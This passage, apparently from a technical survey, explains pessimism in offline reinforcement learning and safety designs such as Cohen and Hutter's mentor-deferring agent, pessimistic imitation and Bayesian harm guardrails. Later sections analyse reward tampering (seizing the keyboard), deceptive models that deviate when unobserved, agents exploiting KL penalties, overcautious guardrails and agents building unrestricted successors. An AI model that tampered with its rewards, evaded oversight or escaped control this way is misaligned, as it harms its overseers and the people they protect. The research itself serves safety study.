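Here Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterward, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. Suppose γ is 0.99, and the agent overestimates an untried action in s′ by 10, which makes its estimate of the value of s′ too high by 10. It then overestimates the action that leads to s′ by 9.9, and the one before that by about 9.8. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent gets no new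 observations to stop the error from spreading. Taking the maximum also brings back the optimizer's curse at every step of the plan.

How much an agent can learn depends on whether the records cover the policy it is meant to learn. A common measure of coverage divides how often that policy takes each action in each state by how often the records contain it, and takes the largest ratio. If a good policy gives a drug to 20% of patients and the records show it for only 1%, the ratio for that drug is 20. If the records never show the drug, the ratio is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) states that in that case no method can consistently improve the policy without further assumptions.

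### Two options with unequal records

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Option A has averaged 0.60 over 400 trials, and option B scored 1.0 in its only trial. An agent that follows the best-guess rule picks B.

To calculate a lower bound instead, the agent can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. If the n trials are independent, the chance of an error of t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this chance to 5% and solving for t gives the margin

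√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)).

The margin for A is 0.068, and its lower bound is about 0.53. The margin for B is 1.36, and its lower bound is −0.36. Rewards are never below 0, so this bound gives the agent no information about B, and the agent picks A. It would pick B instead if B had nine perfect scores in a row, or about 130 trials that averaged 0.65.

A short argument shows what this caution can cost. Let μ(a) be the true mean of option a, m(a) its margin and L(a) its lower bound. Let a* be the option that is really best, and â the option the agent picks. If every average is within its margin of the true mean, then

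μ(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2m(a*).

The first inequality holds because a lower bound is never above the true mean, and the second because the agent picks the highest bound. The third holds because the average for a* is at most one margin below its true mean, and the bound is one more margin below that average. The agent therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best option.

If A is best, the loss is at most 0.136. B's margin doesn't appear in this limit, so testing B poorly doesn't raise it. Even with 1,000 options, A's margin would only have to widen to 0.115 for all the margins to hold at once with 95% probability. If B is best, however, the limit is 2.7, which is useless when rewards can't exceed 1.

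### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this reasoning to plans with many steps. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backward. At step h, it estimates from the records what each action a in each state x would bring, and subtracts a penalty Γ:

Q̂ₕ(x, a) = estimate of [r + V̂ₕ₊₁(next state)] − Γₕ(x, a).

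Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, so the algorithm raises negative results to 0 and caps the rest at the number of steps left. It then chooses the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's value, V̂ₕ(x), when it moves back to the previous step. Each penalty must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error in the estimate it corrects. If there are only a few states and actions, a suitable penalty is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the records show action a in state x at that step, and β is a constant.

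For example, suppose a program plans a two-stage treatment, with a reward only after the second stage. The records contain 99 uses each of drug A and its follow-up treatment, with an average reward of 0.7, but only three uses each of drug B and its follow-up, with an average reward of 0.9. With β = 1 (the proof requires a larger value), the penalty per stage is 0.1 for the drug A plan and 0.5 for the drug B plan.

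| | Average reward | Value at stage 2 | Value at stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Drug B | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, raised to 0 |

The program chooses drug A. The penalties add up along a plan, so a long plan with few records at each step soon loses all its value.

Jin and colleagues proved that if the penalties are large enough to cover the errors, the loss compared with the best policy π* is at most

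2 · Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)].

E_π* is an average over the states and actions that the best policy would encounter. The limit is the same as in the two-option case, added up over the steps. If the plan with drug A is really best and the penalties are valid, the program loses at most 0.4, however little data the records contain about drug B.

The records therefore need to cover only the states that a good policy visits. The program can do better than the doctors who produced the records, even if they made many bad choices, as long as the good choices appear often enough. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the best policy involves treatments missing from the records, the program still does nearly as well as the best policy that the records cover well.

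Without the penalty, the loss would also depend on errors along the path the program chooses, and the program tends to choose a path because of such errors. Subtracting the penalty removes this part of the loss. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always avoid the rest. For any algorithm, there is some problem and set of records for which its average loss, relative to how poorly the records cover the best policy, is at least a fixed constant.

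### Sending unfamiliar actions to an absorbing state

A simpler design replaces the gradual penalty with a line between known and unknown. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, describe one with four steps:

1. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. It marks each state-action pair as known or unknown. In theory, a pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model is accurate there. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and marked a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differed by more than a threshold.
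3. It changes the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent receives a reward of −κ at every step.
4. It makes a plan in the changed model with an ordinary planning program.

HALT is an *absorbing state*, meaning the agent can never leave it. If κ is 1 and γ is 0.99, being in HALT forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 50, and a new plan has a 90% chance of being worth 60 and a 10% chance of going straight to HALT. The new plan is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44, so the agent keeps the familiar one. If the chance of going to HALT were 5%, the new plan would be worth 52, and the agent would switch. Unlike the strict pessimistic rule, MOReL can account for the size of this chance, because the agent relies on its model of the known pairs to calculate how likely it is to leave them.

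This design is equivalent to planning for the worst case if −κ is the lowest possible reward. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model learned from records is undefined outside them, so many complete models agree with the records and differ elsewhere. The paper describes a conservative method as one that chooses the policy that does best under the worst of these models.

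Suppose the plausible set allows anything to happen after an unknown pair. The worst possible outcome is receiving −κ forever, and one model in the set has every unknown pair lead to that. This model is the worst one for every policy, so the agent can plan in it. Unlike with the red and blue sand, the minimum per step and the minimum per trajectory are the same here, because a single model makes all the unknown pairs bad at once.

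The absorbing state must be the worst outcome, though. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated run when it reaches an unreliable pair and counts all later rewards as zero. Zero is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative. But if every familiar action gives a reward of −1, ending a run early gives a higher total than continuing, and a planner that used the zero without any further safeguard would favor the least reliable pairs.

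Kidambi and colleagues also limited the loss compared with the best policy. Apart from errors in modeling the known pairs and in planning, it is at most

(2R/(1 − γ)) · E[γᵀ].

R is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty, and T is the step at which the best policy first uses an unknown pair. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, total rewards range from −100 to 100. If the best policy first uses an unknown pair after 500 steps, the limit is about 1.3. If it does so after 100 steps, the limit is 73, which is not very useful.

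The MOReL paper tested the method on simulated walking robots, with 20 combinations of robot and records. MOReL had the best score in 12, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. A planner that used the learned model without HALT did about as well as some earlier methods, but on three of the four robots its performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which suggests it was exploiting errors in the model. The quality of the records mattered a lot. On one robot, MOReL scored 3,663 with records from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 with records from random actions.

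A related method, MOPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward of each uncertain state-action pair instead of ending the run. According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), both methods assume the agent already knows the reward function. They protect the agent against wrong predictions of what will happen, but not against misjudging what an outcome is worth.

### Pessimism about values and about policies

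Several value functions may fit the same records, and a learner can be pessimistic about them in more than one way. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives an example with one state, two actions and two candidate value functions. With the paper's small constant set to 0.01, the values are as follows:

| | Value of x | Value of y |
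|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

*Policy-centric pessimism* applies the pessimistic rule to whole policies. The lowest value of x is 0.49 and the lowest value of y is 0, so the agent picks x.

*Value-centric pessimism* assumes that the true candidate is the one under which the agent could achieve the least. The best available value is 1 under Candidate 1 and 0.51 under Candidate 2, so the agent assumes Candidate 2 and picks y, the best action under it. If Candidate 1 is true, y yields 1 less than the best action, whereas x would yield only 0.02 less than y if Candidate 2 is true.

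The two rules take the minimum and the maximum in opposite orders. If J_M(π) is the value of policy π under model M, the policy-centric rule solves

max over π of min over M of J_M(π),

while the value-centric rule first finds the model that solves

min over M of max over π of J_M(π),

and then follows the best policy for that model. It prepares the agent for a world in which there is little to gain. That isn't necessarily the world in which the agent's own choice turns out worst.

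Designers use the value-centric rule because many learning methods estimate only Q*, the value of each action if the agent acts perfectly afterward. An agent usually can't calculate from Q* alone how well an imperfect policy would do, so it can't find each policy's worst case. Liu, Snyder and Wei propose going back to the models that could have produced the candidate functions and picking the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across them. Their method gives less weight to a model if the records offer poor support for that model's best policy. In another of their examples, action x is worth 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other, y is the reverse, and z is worth 0.99 under both. Their method picks z, whereas the value-centric rule picks x or y and may get 0.

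They also proved that an agent can know a lot about Q* and still be unable to find a safe policy. In a simplified version of their proof, the agent's first choice leads to one of two branches. In the first branch, the recorded final action gives a reward of 1. In the second, the recorded action gives 0, and two untested actions give 1 and −2. A perfectly informed agent could get 1 in either branch, so Q* gives both branches the same value. An agent that avoids untested actions needs to reach the first branch, but it can't tell from these values which choice leads there. If there are too few records to show which choice is right, the agent has to guess, and loses about 0.5 in reward on average.

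A floor based on the best an agent could do in a state can be misleading. The agent should calculate the floor from the actions it would actually take.

### When other rules do as well

A rule is *minimax optimal* if no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss, usually up to a constant or slowly growing factor. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, showed that pessimism is not the only rule with this property. They studied one-step choices and compared rules that score each option by

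average + α/√n.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero gives the best-guess rule, and a positive α makes it optimistic. In the two-option example, the 95% margins correspond to an α of −1.36 or +1.36.

| Rule | Score of A (400 trials) | Score of B (1 trial) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.53 | −0.36 | A |
| Best guess | 0.60 | 1.00 | B |
| Optimistic | 0.67 | 2.36 | B |

If B's true mean is 0.9, the pessimistic agent loses 0.3 by picking A. If it is 0.2, the other two agents lose 0.4 by picking B. A single trial can't rule out either possibility, so any rule does badly in some cases. Xiao and colleagues proved that all the rules in this family have nearly the lowest possible worst-case loss, as long as α isn't too large in either direction. They also proved that no algorithm is best for every problem.

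Pessimism works well if the records cover at least one good option thoroughly, while optimism works well if they cover all the bad options thoroughly, because the agent can then rule those out and pick something untested. The second condition is harder to meet when there are many options. If the records thoroughly cover five of ten options, chosen at random, the optimistic rule has the better guarantee only when those five are the worst five, which happens once in 252 cases. With two options, of which the records cover one, each rule has the better guarantee half the time. Simulations by Xiao and colleagues also favored pessimism when there were many options.

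If real records come from people who were trying to do well, good options probably appear in them more often than they would by chance, which favors pessimism. Poor records favor other approaches, including the Bayesian one that Ni and colleagues recommend.

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a standard by which pessimism would be best, and found one that weighs a rule's loss against how hard it is to estimate the best option's value. A rule may lose a lot when the best option is barely tested, but must do well when it is well tested. The lower bound proved by Jin and colleagues similarly compares the loss with how well the records cover the best policy. Someone who thinks an agent should be judged as harshly for missing an untested opportunity as for missing a well-tested one has no reason to accept this standard, and the ordinary minimax criterion doesn't favor pessimism.

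### How large the penalty should be

In theory, the penalty follows from a confidence level. In practice, designers usually multiply the disagreement among several networks by a constant that they have to choose. Zhang and colleagues use two networks and define the lower bound of an action's value as

(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − β · |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

They set β to 1 in all their tests. The formula then always returns the lower of the two estimates, which is the floor value for a plausible set with two members. For example, if the networks estimate 8 and 6, the bound is 7 − 1 = 6. Their program uses the bound to find safer actions close to those of its current policy. They reason that a better-trained policy needs less pessimism, so the distance the program may move from that policy shrinks to zero during training.

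Other designers adjust the penalty to the task or the state. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) divides the disagreement among networks by a typical prediction error, measured on records set aside for that purpose. A result above 1 suggests that the records cover the state poorly, and the program becomes more cautious there. This rescaling matters because the same amount of disagreement can be large in one task and small in another. On one set of records for a simulated hopping robot, removing the rescaling reduced the score from 59.3 to 16.1, where random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

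The program also subtracts κ times the disagreement from its value estimates. With κ = 1, it scored 77.4 on a walking task and only 13.7 on the hopping task, both lower than its scores with κ = 0 (82.5 and 58.1). Upadhyay concludes that no single κ suits every task, and chooses it separately for each one by checking the results on the records he set aside. Across four tasks, these separate choices averaged 59.4 and κ = 0 averaged 57.7, a small difference that comes from a single training run per task. The results are stronger evidence that too large a penalty can ruin a policy than that tuning κ for each task helps.

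### Missing data and missing definitions

These methods assume that every state and action has a true reward, which isn't the case when an agent's goal is undefined for some states. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards come from this true function, perhaps with random noise, so more records tend to bring the estimate closer to it. Kidambi and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function from the start. In both cases the penalty measures missing data, but an agent can have plenty of data about a state that its goal doesn't define.

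Suppose an agent has made carbon-14 diamond 10,000 times. It predicts the results almost perfectly, its networks' predictions agree, and MOReL marks the process as known. If the agent's reward program still uses the old label for carbon, the diamond gets full value with no penalty, even though the definition doesn't cover it. Now suppose the agent could make ordinary diamond in a new kind of furnace. It has no records of the furnace, so MOReL treats the process as unknown, even though the definition clearly covers ordinary diamond. A count of records can therefore include outcomes the definition doesn't cover and exclude ones it does.

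*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that pessimistic learners can succeed even with wrong rewards, so good benchmark scores don't show that the penalty makes up for a missing definition either.

A designer could instead count the author's judgments. The agent would then penalize states unlike any that the author has evaluated, however well it could predict them. This fits the problem better, but the formula for the margin no longer makes sense, because Hoeffding's inequality is about random results with a fixed mean. If the author says clearly that carbon-14 diamond is worthless, asking her another 99 times adds nothing. And if Hart is right about rules, there may be no fixed value to estimate before she answers.

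The argument behind the guarantee carries over more easily, because it doesn't depend on statistics. If each option's true value lies between its floor and its ceiling, an agent that picks the option with the highest floor loses at most the gap between the best option's floor and ceiling. In the diamond example, that gap is 12 if carbon-14 diamond is best and 0 if ordinary diamond is. This supports the critics who argued that a planner can leave ambiguous cases undecided, as long as the definition clearly covers one good plan.

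The argument requires the floors to be below the true values. In the two-option example, Hoeffding's inequality ensures this with a known probability if the trials are independent. For an uncovered state, whether the floor is below the true value depends on whether the designer's plausible set includes the author's actual preferences. Upadhyay chooses the size of the penalty by checking rewards on records set aside from the data. The designer can't do this for an uncovered state, because nobody has recorded a reward for it.

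## Planning for the worst plausible world and deferring to a mentor

A designer who can't test whether the plausible set includes the truth could instead make the set so broad that it almost certainly does. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that considers every program, up to some limit on time and memory, that could be producing its observations and rewards. A *mentor* (a person or a trusted policy) sometimes chooses actions in its place. The agent would need far too much computation to run on a realistic problem. But Cohen and Hutter proved that, with suitable settings, it probably won't be the first to cause a given disaster, even one that its designers never described.

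### How the agent chooses an action

The agent's hypotheses are *world models*, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward that could follow an action. These probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. In one world model, for example, rewards might stop once anyone presses a certain button. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

At each step, the agent does the following:

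1. It updates its posterior over the world models and ranks them by weight.
2. It keeps the top models until together they hold more than a share β of the posterior.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any model it kept.
4. It picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

This is policy-centric pessimism, where the plausible set consists of the models the agent kept. Each value is an expected discounted reward, scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has four models and is comparing two policies.

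| World model | Posterior weight | Value of familiar policy | Value of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 2% | 0.5 | 0 |

A best-guess agent picks the new policy, which is worth about 0.79 on average, compared with 0.59 for the familiar one. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 also picks the new policy, because it keeps only A and B. With β = 0.95, the agent also keeps C, so the new policy's lowest value falls to 0.1 and the agent picks the familiar one. It still ignores D, whereas the strict pessimistic rule lets every remote possibility count against a plan.

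An agent this cautious might never discover a good strategy by itself, so it sometimes defers to the mentor. To decide when, it also keeps a posterior over the policies the mentor might be following. It draws one world model and one mentor policy at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value X of that policy in that world. It then compares X with Y, the lowest plausible value of its own best plan, and defers if

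X > Y + Z,

where Z is a positive random number, for instance one spread evenly between 0 and 2. If X is 0.7 and Y is 0.5, the agent defers with probability 10%. The more the mentor might gain, the likelier the agent is to defer. It also defers whenever Y is 0, since every plan it could make might then plausibly earn nothing.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Let μ be the true world model, and let E be an event that has never happened, such as the creation of a carbon-14 diamond. A rival model, μ_E, is identical to μ until E happens and then gives a reward of zero forever. Because E hasn't happened, the two models have made the same predictions so far, so no past evidence can favor one over the other, and the ratio of their weights, c_E, stays at its prior value.

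If μ_E is among the models the agent keeps, any plan that would cause E right away has a lowest value of 0. The agent chooses another plan if one has a lowest value above 0. Otherwise Y is 0 and the agent defers to the mentor, so the agent doesn't cause E in either case.

The argument fails only if μ_E drops out of the set. The agent can leave out models with a total weight of at most 1 − β, so it must keep μ_E as long as the weight of μ_E is above that amount. Since the ratio c_E is fixed, this weight can fall that far only if the weight of the true model falls too. That can happen through bad luck, but a standard inequality about fair bets limits the risk. The chance that the true model's weight ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

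1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model.

Suppose w(μ) is 0.1 and c_E is 0.001, so μ_E starts with a weight of one in ten thousand. To keep the chance of failure at or below 1%, we must set 1 − β to one in a million. The agent could then drop μ_E only after its weight fell to a hundredth of its starting value. The same 1% limit covers every event whose c_E is at least 0.001, because the guarantee fails for any of them only if the true model's weight falls too far.

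The designers don't have to define the disaster they fear. They need to know only how hard such an event is to compute and how small c_E might be. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Michael Cohen (2020) gives the example of the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

c_E could be extremely small. A common prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program. Under this prior, a c_E of 0.001 corresponds to an event that takes only about ten extra bits to describe. If the description took 100 bits, about a dozen letters of ordinary text, 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻³³ for the same guarantee. A larger w(μ) helps a little, so Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first actions, so that the true model has gained weight by the time the agent takes over.

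The theorem has several other conditions:

- **The true world is in the class.** The agent's set must include a correct model of its environment, and for the performance results it must also include the mentor's actual policy.
- **The event is computable within the limits.** Some program must be able to check at each step whether E has happened, without using more time or memory than the agent's models may use.
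- **Rewards have a lowest value.** The agent can treat zero as the worst case because it assumes that rewards never fall below it. The actual rewards must always be slightly above zero, or the agent might defer too often, though this would weaken only its performance and not its safety.

The theorem also covers only the action that completes E. An action that will probably lead to E next year is a separate event, which a program might need much more computation to recognize. If the mentor causes E, the theorem gives no further protection against it.

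### Good events are unprecedented too

The proof does not depend on whether E is bad. One rival model gives zero reward after the first carbon-14 diamond, and another does so after the first ordinary diamond from a new furnace. Unlike MOReL, Cohen and Hutter's agent can therefore be cautious about carbon-14 diamond even if it predicts the chemistry perfectly, but it may also refuse to use the harmless furnace.

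Every moment is new in some way, if only because the clouds have never been arranged exactly as they are now. The agent can still act because complicated events have a very small c_E, so their rival models usually fall outside the set it keeps. With a higher β, the agent avoids more complicated novelties as well as simple ones.

The mentor can make an event familiar to the agent. If the mentor produces a carbon-14 diamond and rewards continue, the agent can rule out the model in which they stop. But the agent learns only what is rewarded, which may not be what the goal's author wants.

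### How well the agent performs

Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the limit, the pessimistic policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. Models that keep making wrong predictions about what the agent sees lose their weight. Eventually, the remaining models all agree about the results of the agent's usual behavior, and the lowest plausible value of that behavior approaches its true value. If the mentor still seemed to have a better strategy, the agent would keep deferring until it had learned that strategy too.

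The probability of deferring also approaches zero, but the agent may never stop deferring entirely. If the probability at step t were 1/t, for example, the agent would defer about 14 times on average in its first million steps, and the expected total would keep growing without limit. These results also don't show how long learning takes. In more restricted settings, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves finite guarantees for learners that ask for help, and Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves them for learners that can abstain but have no mentor.

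The agent can do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5, and so earns 0.75 on average. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1.

An observer who watches the choices will therefore become 99% sure that the coin favors heads, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. The precedent theorem allows the mentor to cause this new event. When β is close enough to 1, the mentor will probably make the choice that convinces the observer, even though the agent's earlier choices made that possible. A mentor who is safe when acting alone could similarly complete a disaster that the agent's actions had prepared.

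In his post, Cohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be once β was high enough for people to trust it, and that it might never become much better than a human. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed, so an agent with β = 0.99 could outperform them by using those patterns. But the example above required β = 0.999999 for an event that takes ten bits to describe, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

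The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized the work in a comment on the post. He notes that designers usually train a separate program to detect new situations, whereas here the agent's own beliefs determine when it defers. He thinks people underrate how much safer AI systems would be if they simply avoided drastic actions in new situations. He mainly doubts whether any method that ignores what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other approaches.

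Cohen also worries that approximations might lose the safety guarantee. He suggests replacing the search over all world models with an opponent that looks for a simple model which fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. This approach would be only as good as the opponent's search.

### Tampering with rewards

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own rewards. Suppose that operators enter the agent's rewards on a keyboard. At least two world models fit everything the agent has seen, one in which rewards depend on how satisfied the operators are and another in which they depend on which keys somebody presses. If the second model is right, the agent would get the highest possible reward by taking over the keyboard.

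For example, suppose the keyboard model has 80% of the posterior and the satisfaction model has 20%. Taking over the keyboard is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second, while ordinary work is worth 0.7 under both. A best-guess agent takes over the keyboard, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. An agent with β = 0.9 keeps both models and does the work. With β = 0.75, it keeps only the keyboard model and takes over the keyboard.

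A best-guess agent might also try tampering to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent doesn't need to find out, because ordinary work satisfies both models. Cohen expects a much lower β would be enough here than for the precedent theorem. But this depends on the satisfaction model having enough weight, and a program that describes what satisfies people may be much longer than one that describes a keyboard. Cohen and Hutter say that people should take the argument for danger more seriously than the argument for reassurance.

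### Doing only what the mentor would surely do

An agent can also do without rewards and imitate the mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies pessimism to the mentor's behavior. The imitator keeps a set of plausible mentor policies and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the mentor. Suppose one policy goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, and another goes each way 50% of the time. The imitator goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30%, and asks the mentor 20%.

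In a simulated travel agency, the mentor recommended restaurants to three clients who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible mentor policies. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, which is about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. The general guarantee, a limit on the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, is far weaker. With this simulation's settings, the limit is above 10⁴², which is too high to constrain a run of this length.

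In the discussion of Cohen's 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano questioned how often such an imitator would have to ask. Many wrong models might match the mentor except at one moment, different for each model, when they predict something catastrophic. The imitator might then need a separate question to refute each one. Christiano suggested that a correct model could easily take 100 more bits to specify than a dangerous one. The dangerous models could then have 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight, and asking a number of questions proportional to that ratio would be hopeless.

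Cohen replied that a dangerous model has to work out both what the mentor would do and when to deviate, so the correct model should be simpler. He also expected many dangerous models to deviate at the same important moments, when one answer would refute them all. Christiano disagreed on both points, arguing that the shortest program that predicts a person may not contain a simple, extractable model of that person. He also argued that a dangerous model that reasons about when to deviate would avoid moments when the imitator was likely to ask. Neither could settle how much weight the dangerous models would have.

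Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalizing it for departing from an earlier model that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian. For every model of the mentor, another model makes the same predictions until a new event E, then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. An imitator that considers both models can't rule out the second before E happens, so afterward it gives reward-maximizing behavior some probability, even if the real mentor would never act that way.

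The usual penalty, KL divergence, measures departure with logarithms. If the rivals hold a thousandth of the imitator's weight, an agent that switches to maximizing reward after E incurs a total penalty of at most ln 1000, or about 6.9, however long it continues. More training data helps very little, because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but an agent that can wait will still meet one eventually.

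Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument by training agents based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher. The agents earned rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, and each had a total penalty budget of 10 or 20 per conversation. They learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the penalty came at the start, when the agents switched to silence. In 89% of comparisons, another language model rated the original model's teaching better than that of the agents with a budget of 20.

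A budget of 10 allows the agent to behave in a way the imitator would only about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. The experiment shows that an agent can, within a small budget, exploit simple behavior to which an imitator still gives some probability. It doesn't show that the agent will find a general strategy for maximizing reward, as in the theorem.

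As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty against the pessimistic imitator. As long as the true mentor policy is in its plausible set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. Any agent that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the mentor. If the mentor would never take some action, the agent can't take it either. The agent may find that no action is permitted, and then it has to ask for help. They couldn't test the remedy because nobody knew how to approximate the imitator efficiently.

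### Cautious bounds on harm

The same idea can be used to check another AI system's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory. A theory is plausible enough if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and all likelier ones.

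Suppose three theories have weights of 70%, 25% and 5% and give an action a 1%, 2% and 60% chance of harm. The weighted average is 4.2%, so a guardrail that uses the average and blocks anything above 5% would allow the action. The cautious guardrail instead uses the highest estimate among the plausible theories. It blocks the action if α is 0.04, because the third theory then counts as plausible, but allows it if α is 0.1, which excludes that theory. If α is small enough compared with the prior weight of the true theory, the highest estimate will probably never be below the true chance of harm.

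Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a simulated game with ten options, where the agent sought high rewards but too high a reward caused an explosion. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent with α close to 1 because it rarely rejected anything. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged across theories. The results give little reason to prefer the worst plausible theory to the average, except where avoiding explosions matters far more than reward. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems and suggest a mentor as one remedy.

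Unlike the precedent theorem, this method requires some definition of harm, though the posterior can include several interpretations of it. The method can also apply to tampering. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when somebody records harm. The two agree as long as the recording works, so the guardrail will probably keep both if α is small enough. If interfering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so.

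Later proposals build on this approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that keeps a posterior over theories of the world and uses it to answer questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted probability of harm too far above what it would be if the system always abstained. If harm is 50% likely whether or not the system answers, this guardrail can allow the answer, whereas one with a fixed limit of 5% would block it.

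### A large loss in place of the worst case

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler way to make an agent avoid new events. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world models also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number. The agent maximizes its expected reward as usual. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it avoids trying something new because that could improve its reward only slightly but might bring a reward of −L.

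If the agent has a probability p of receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the value of its best policy is −1 or lower, so it must do so if p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. The agent also lets randomly chosen mentors act from time to time so that it can learn from them.

The probability p comes from rivals like μ_E. For every world model that fits the past, the agent's prior includes programs that copy the model until some simple event happens and then give −L. In Cohen and Hutter's proof, the true model's rival could drop out if the true model lost weight. Here every surviving model has rivals with a fixed share of its weight, and an average includes them all. The new guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the true model's prior weight, and it holds with certainty. If L is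 at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E and C is a constant, the agent's own policy will never cause E before a mentor does.

Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the guarantee requires. It also doubles the limit that Ebtekar and Cohen prove for the expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety, which is

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)).

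With L = 1,999, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.1, the limit is about 460,000 steps. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is above 10³², so the guarantee would allow the agent to defer throughout any realistic lifetime. The agent could defer far less than the limit allows. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether some value of L gives both safety and good performance.

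They also proved how fast the agent learns, which Cohen and Hutter had not. The agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only about T^(2/3) of its first T steps, or 10,000 of the first million, if we ignore constants and slowly growing factors.

In a variant of the design, rewards in the world models stay between 0 and 1, but some models stop making predictions at a certain point. The agent then counts every missing reward as −L. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines such gaps more generally. Wyeth and Hutter argue that treating a gap as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as treating it as a chance that the agent dies, which researchers sometimes do. A model with a gap needs a rule for the part it leaves out, as does a goal that covers only some states.

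The agent still can't tell good novelty from bad. If a result requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent may be unable to achieve it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors whose safety people can verify. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

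## When pessimism blocks useful action

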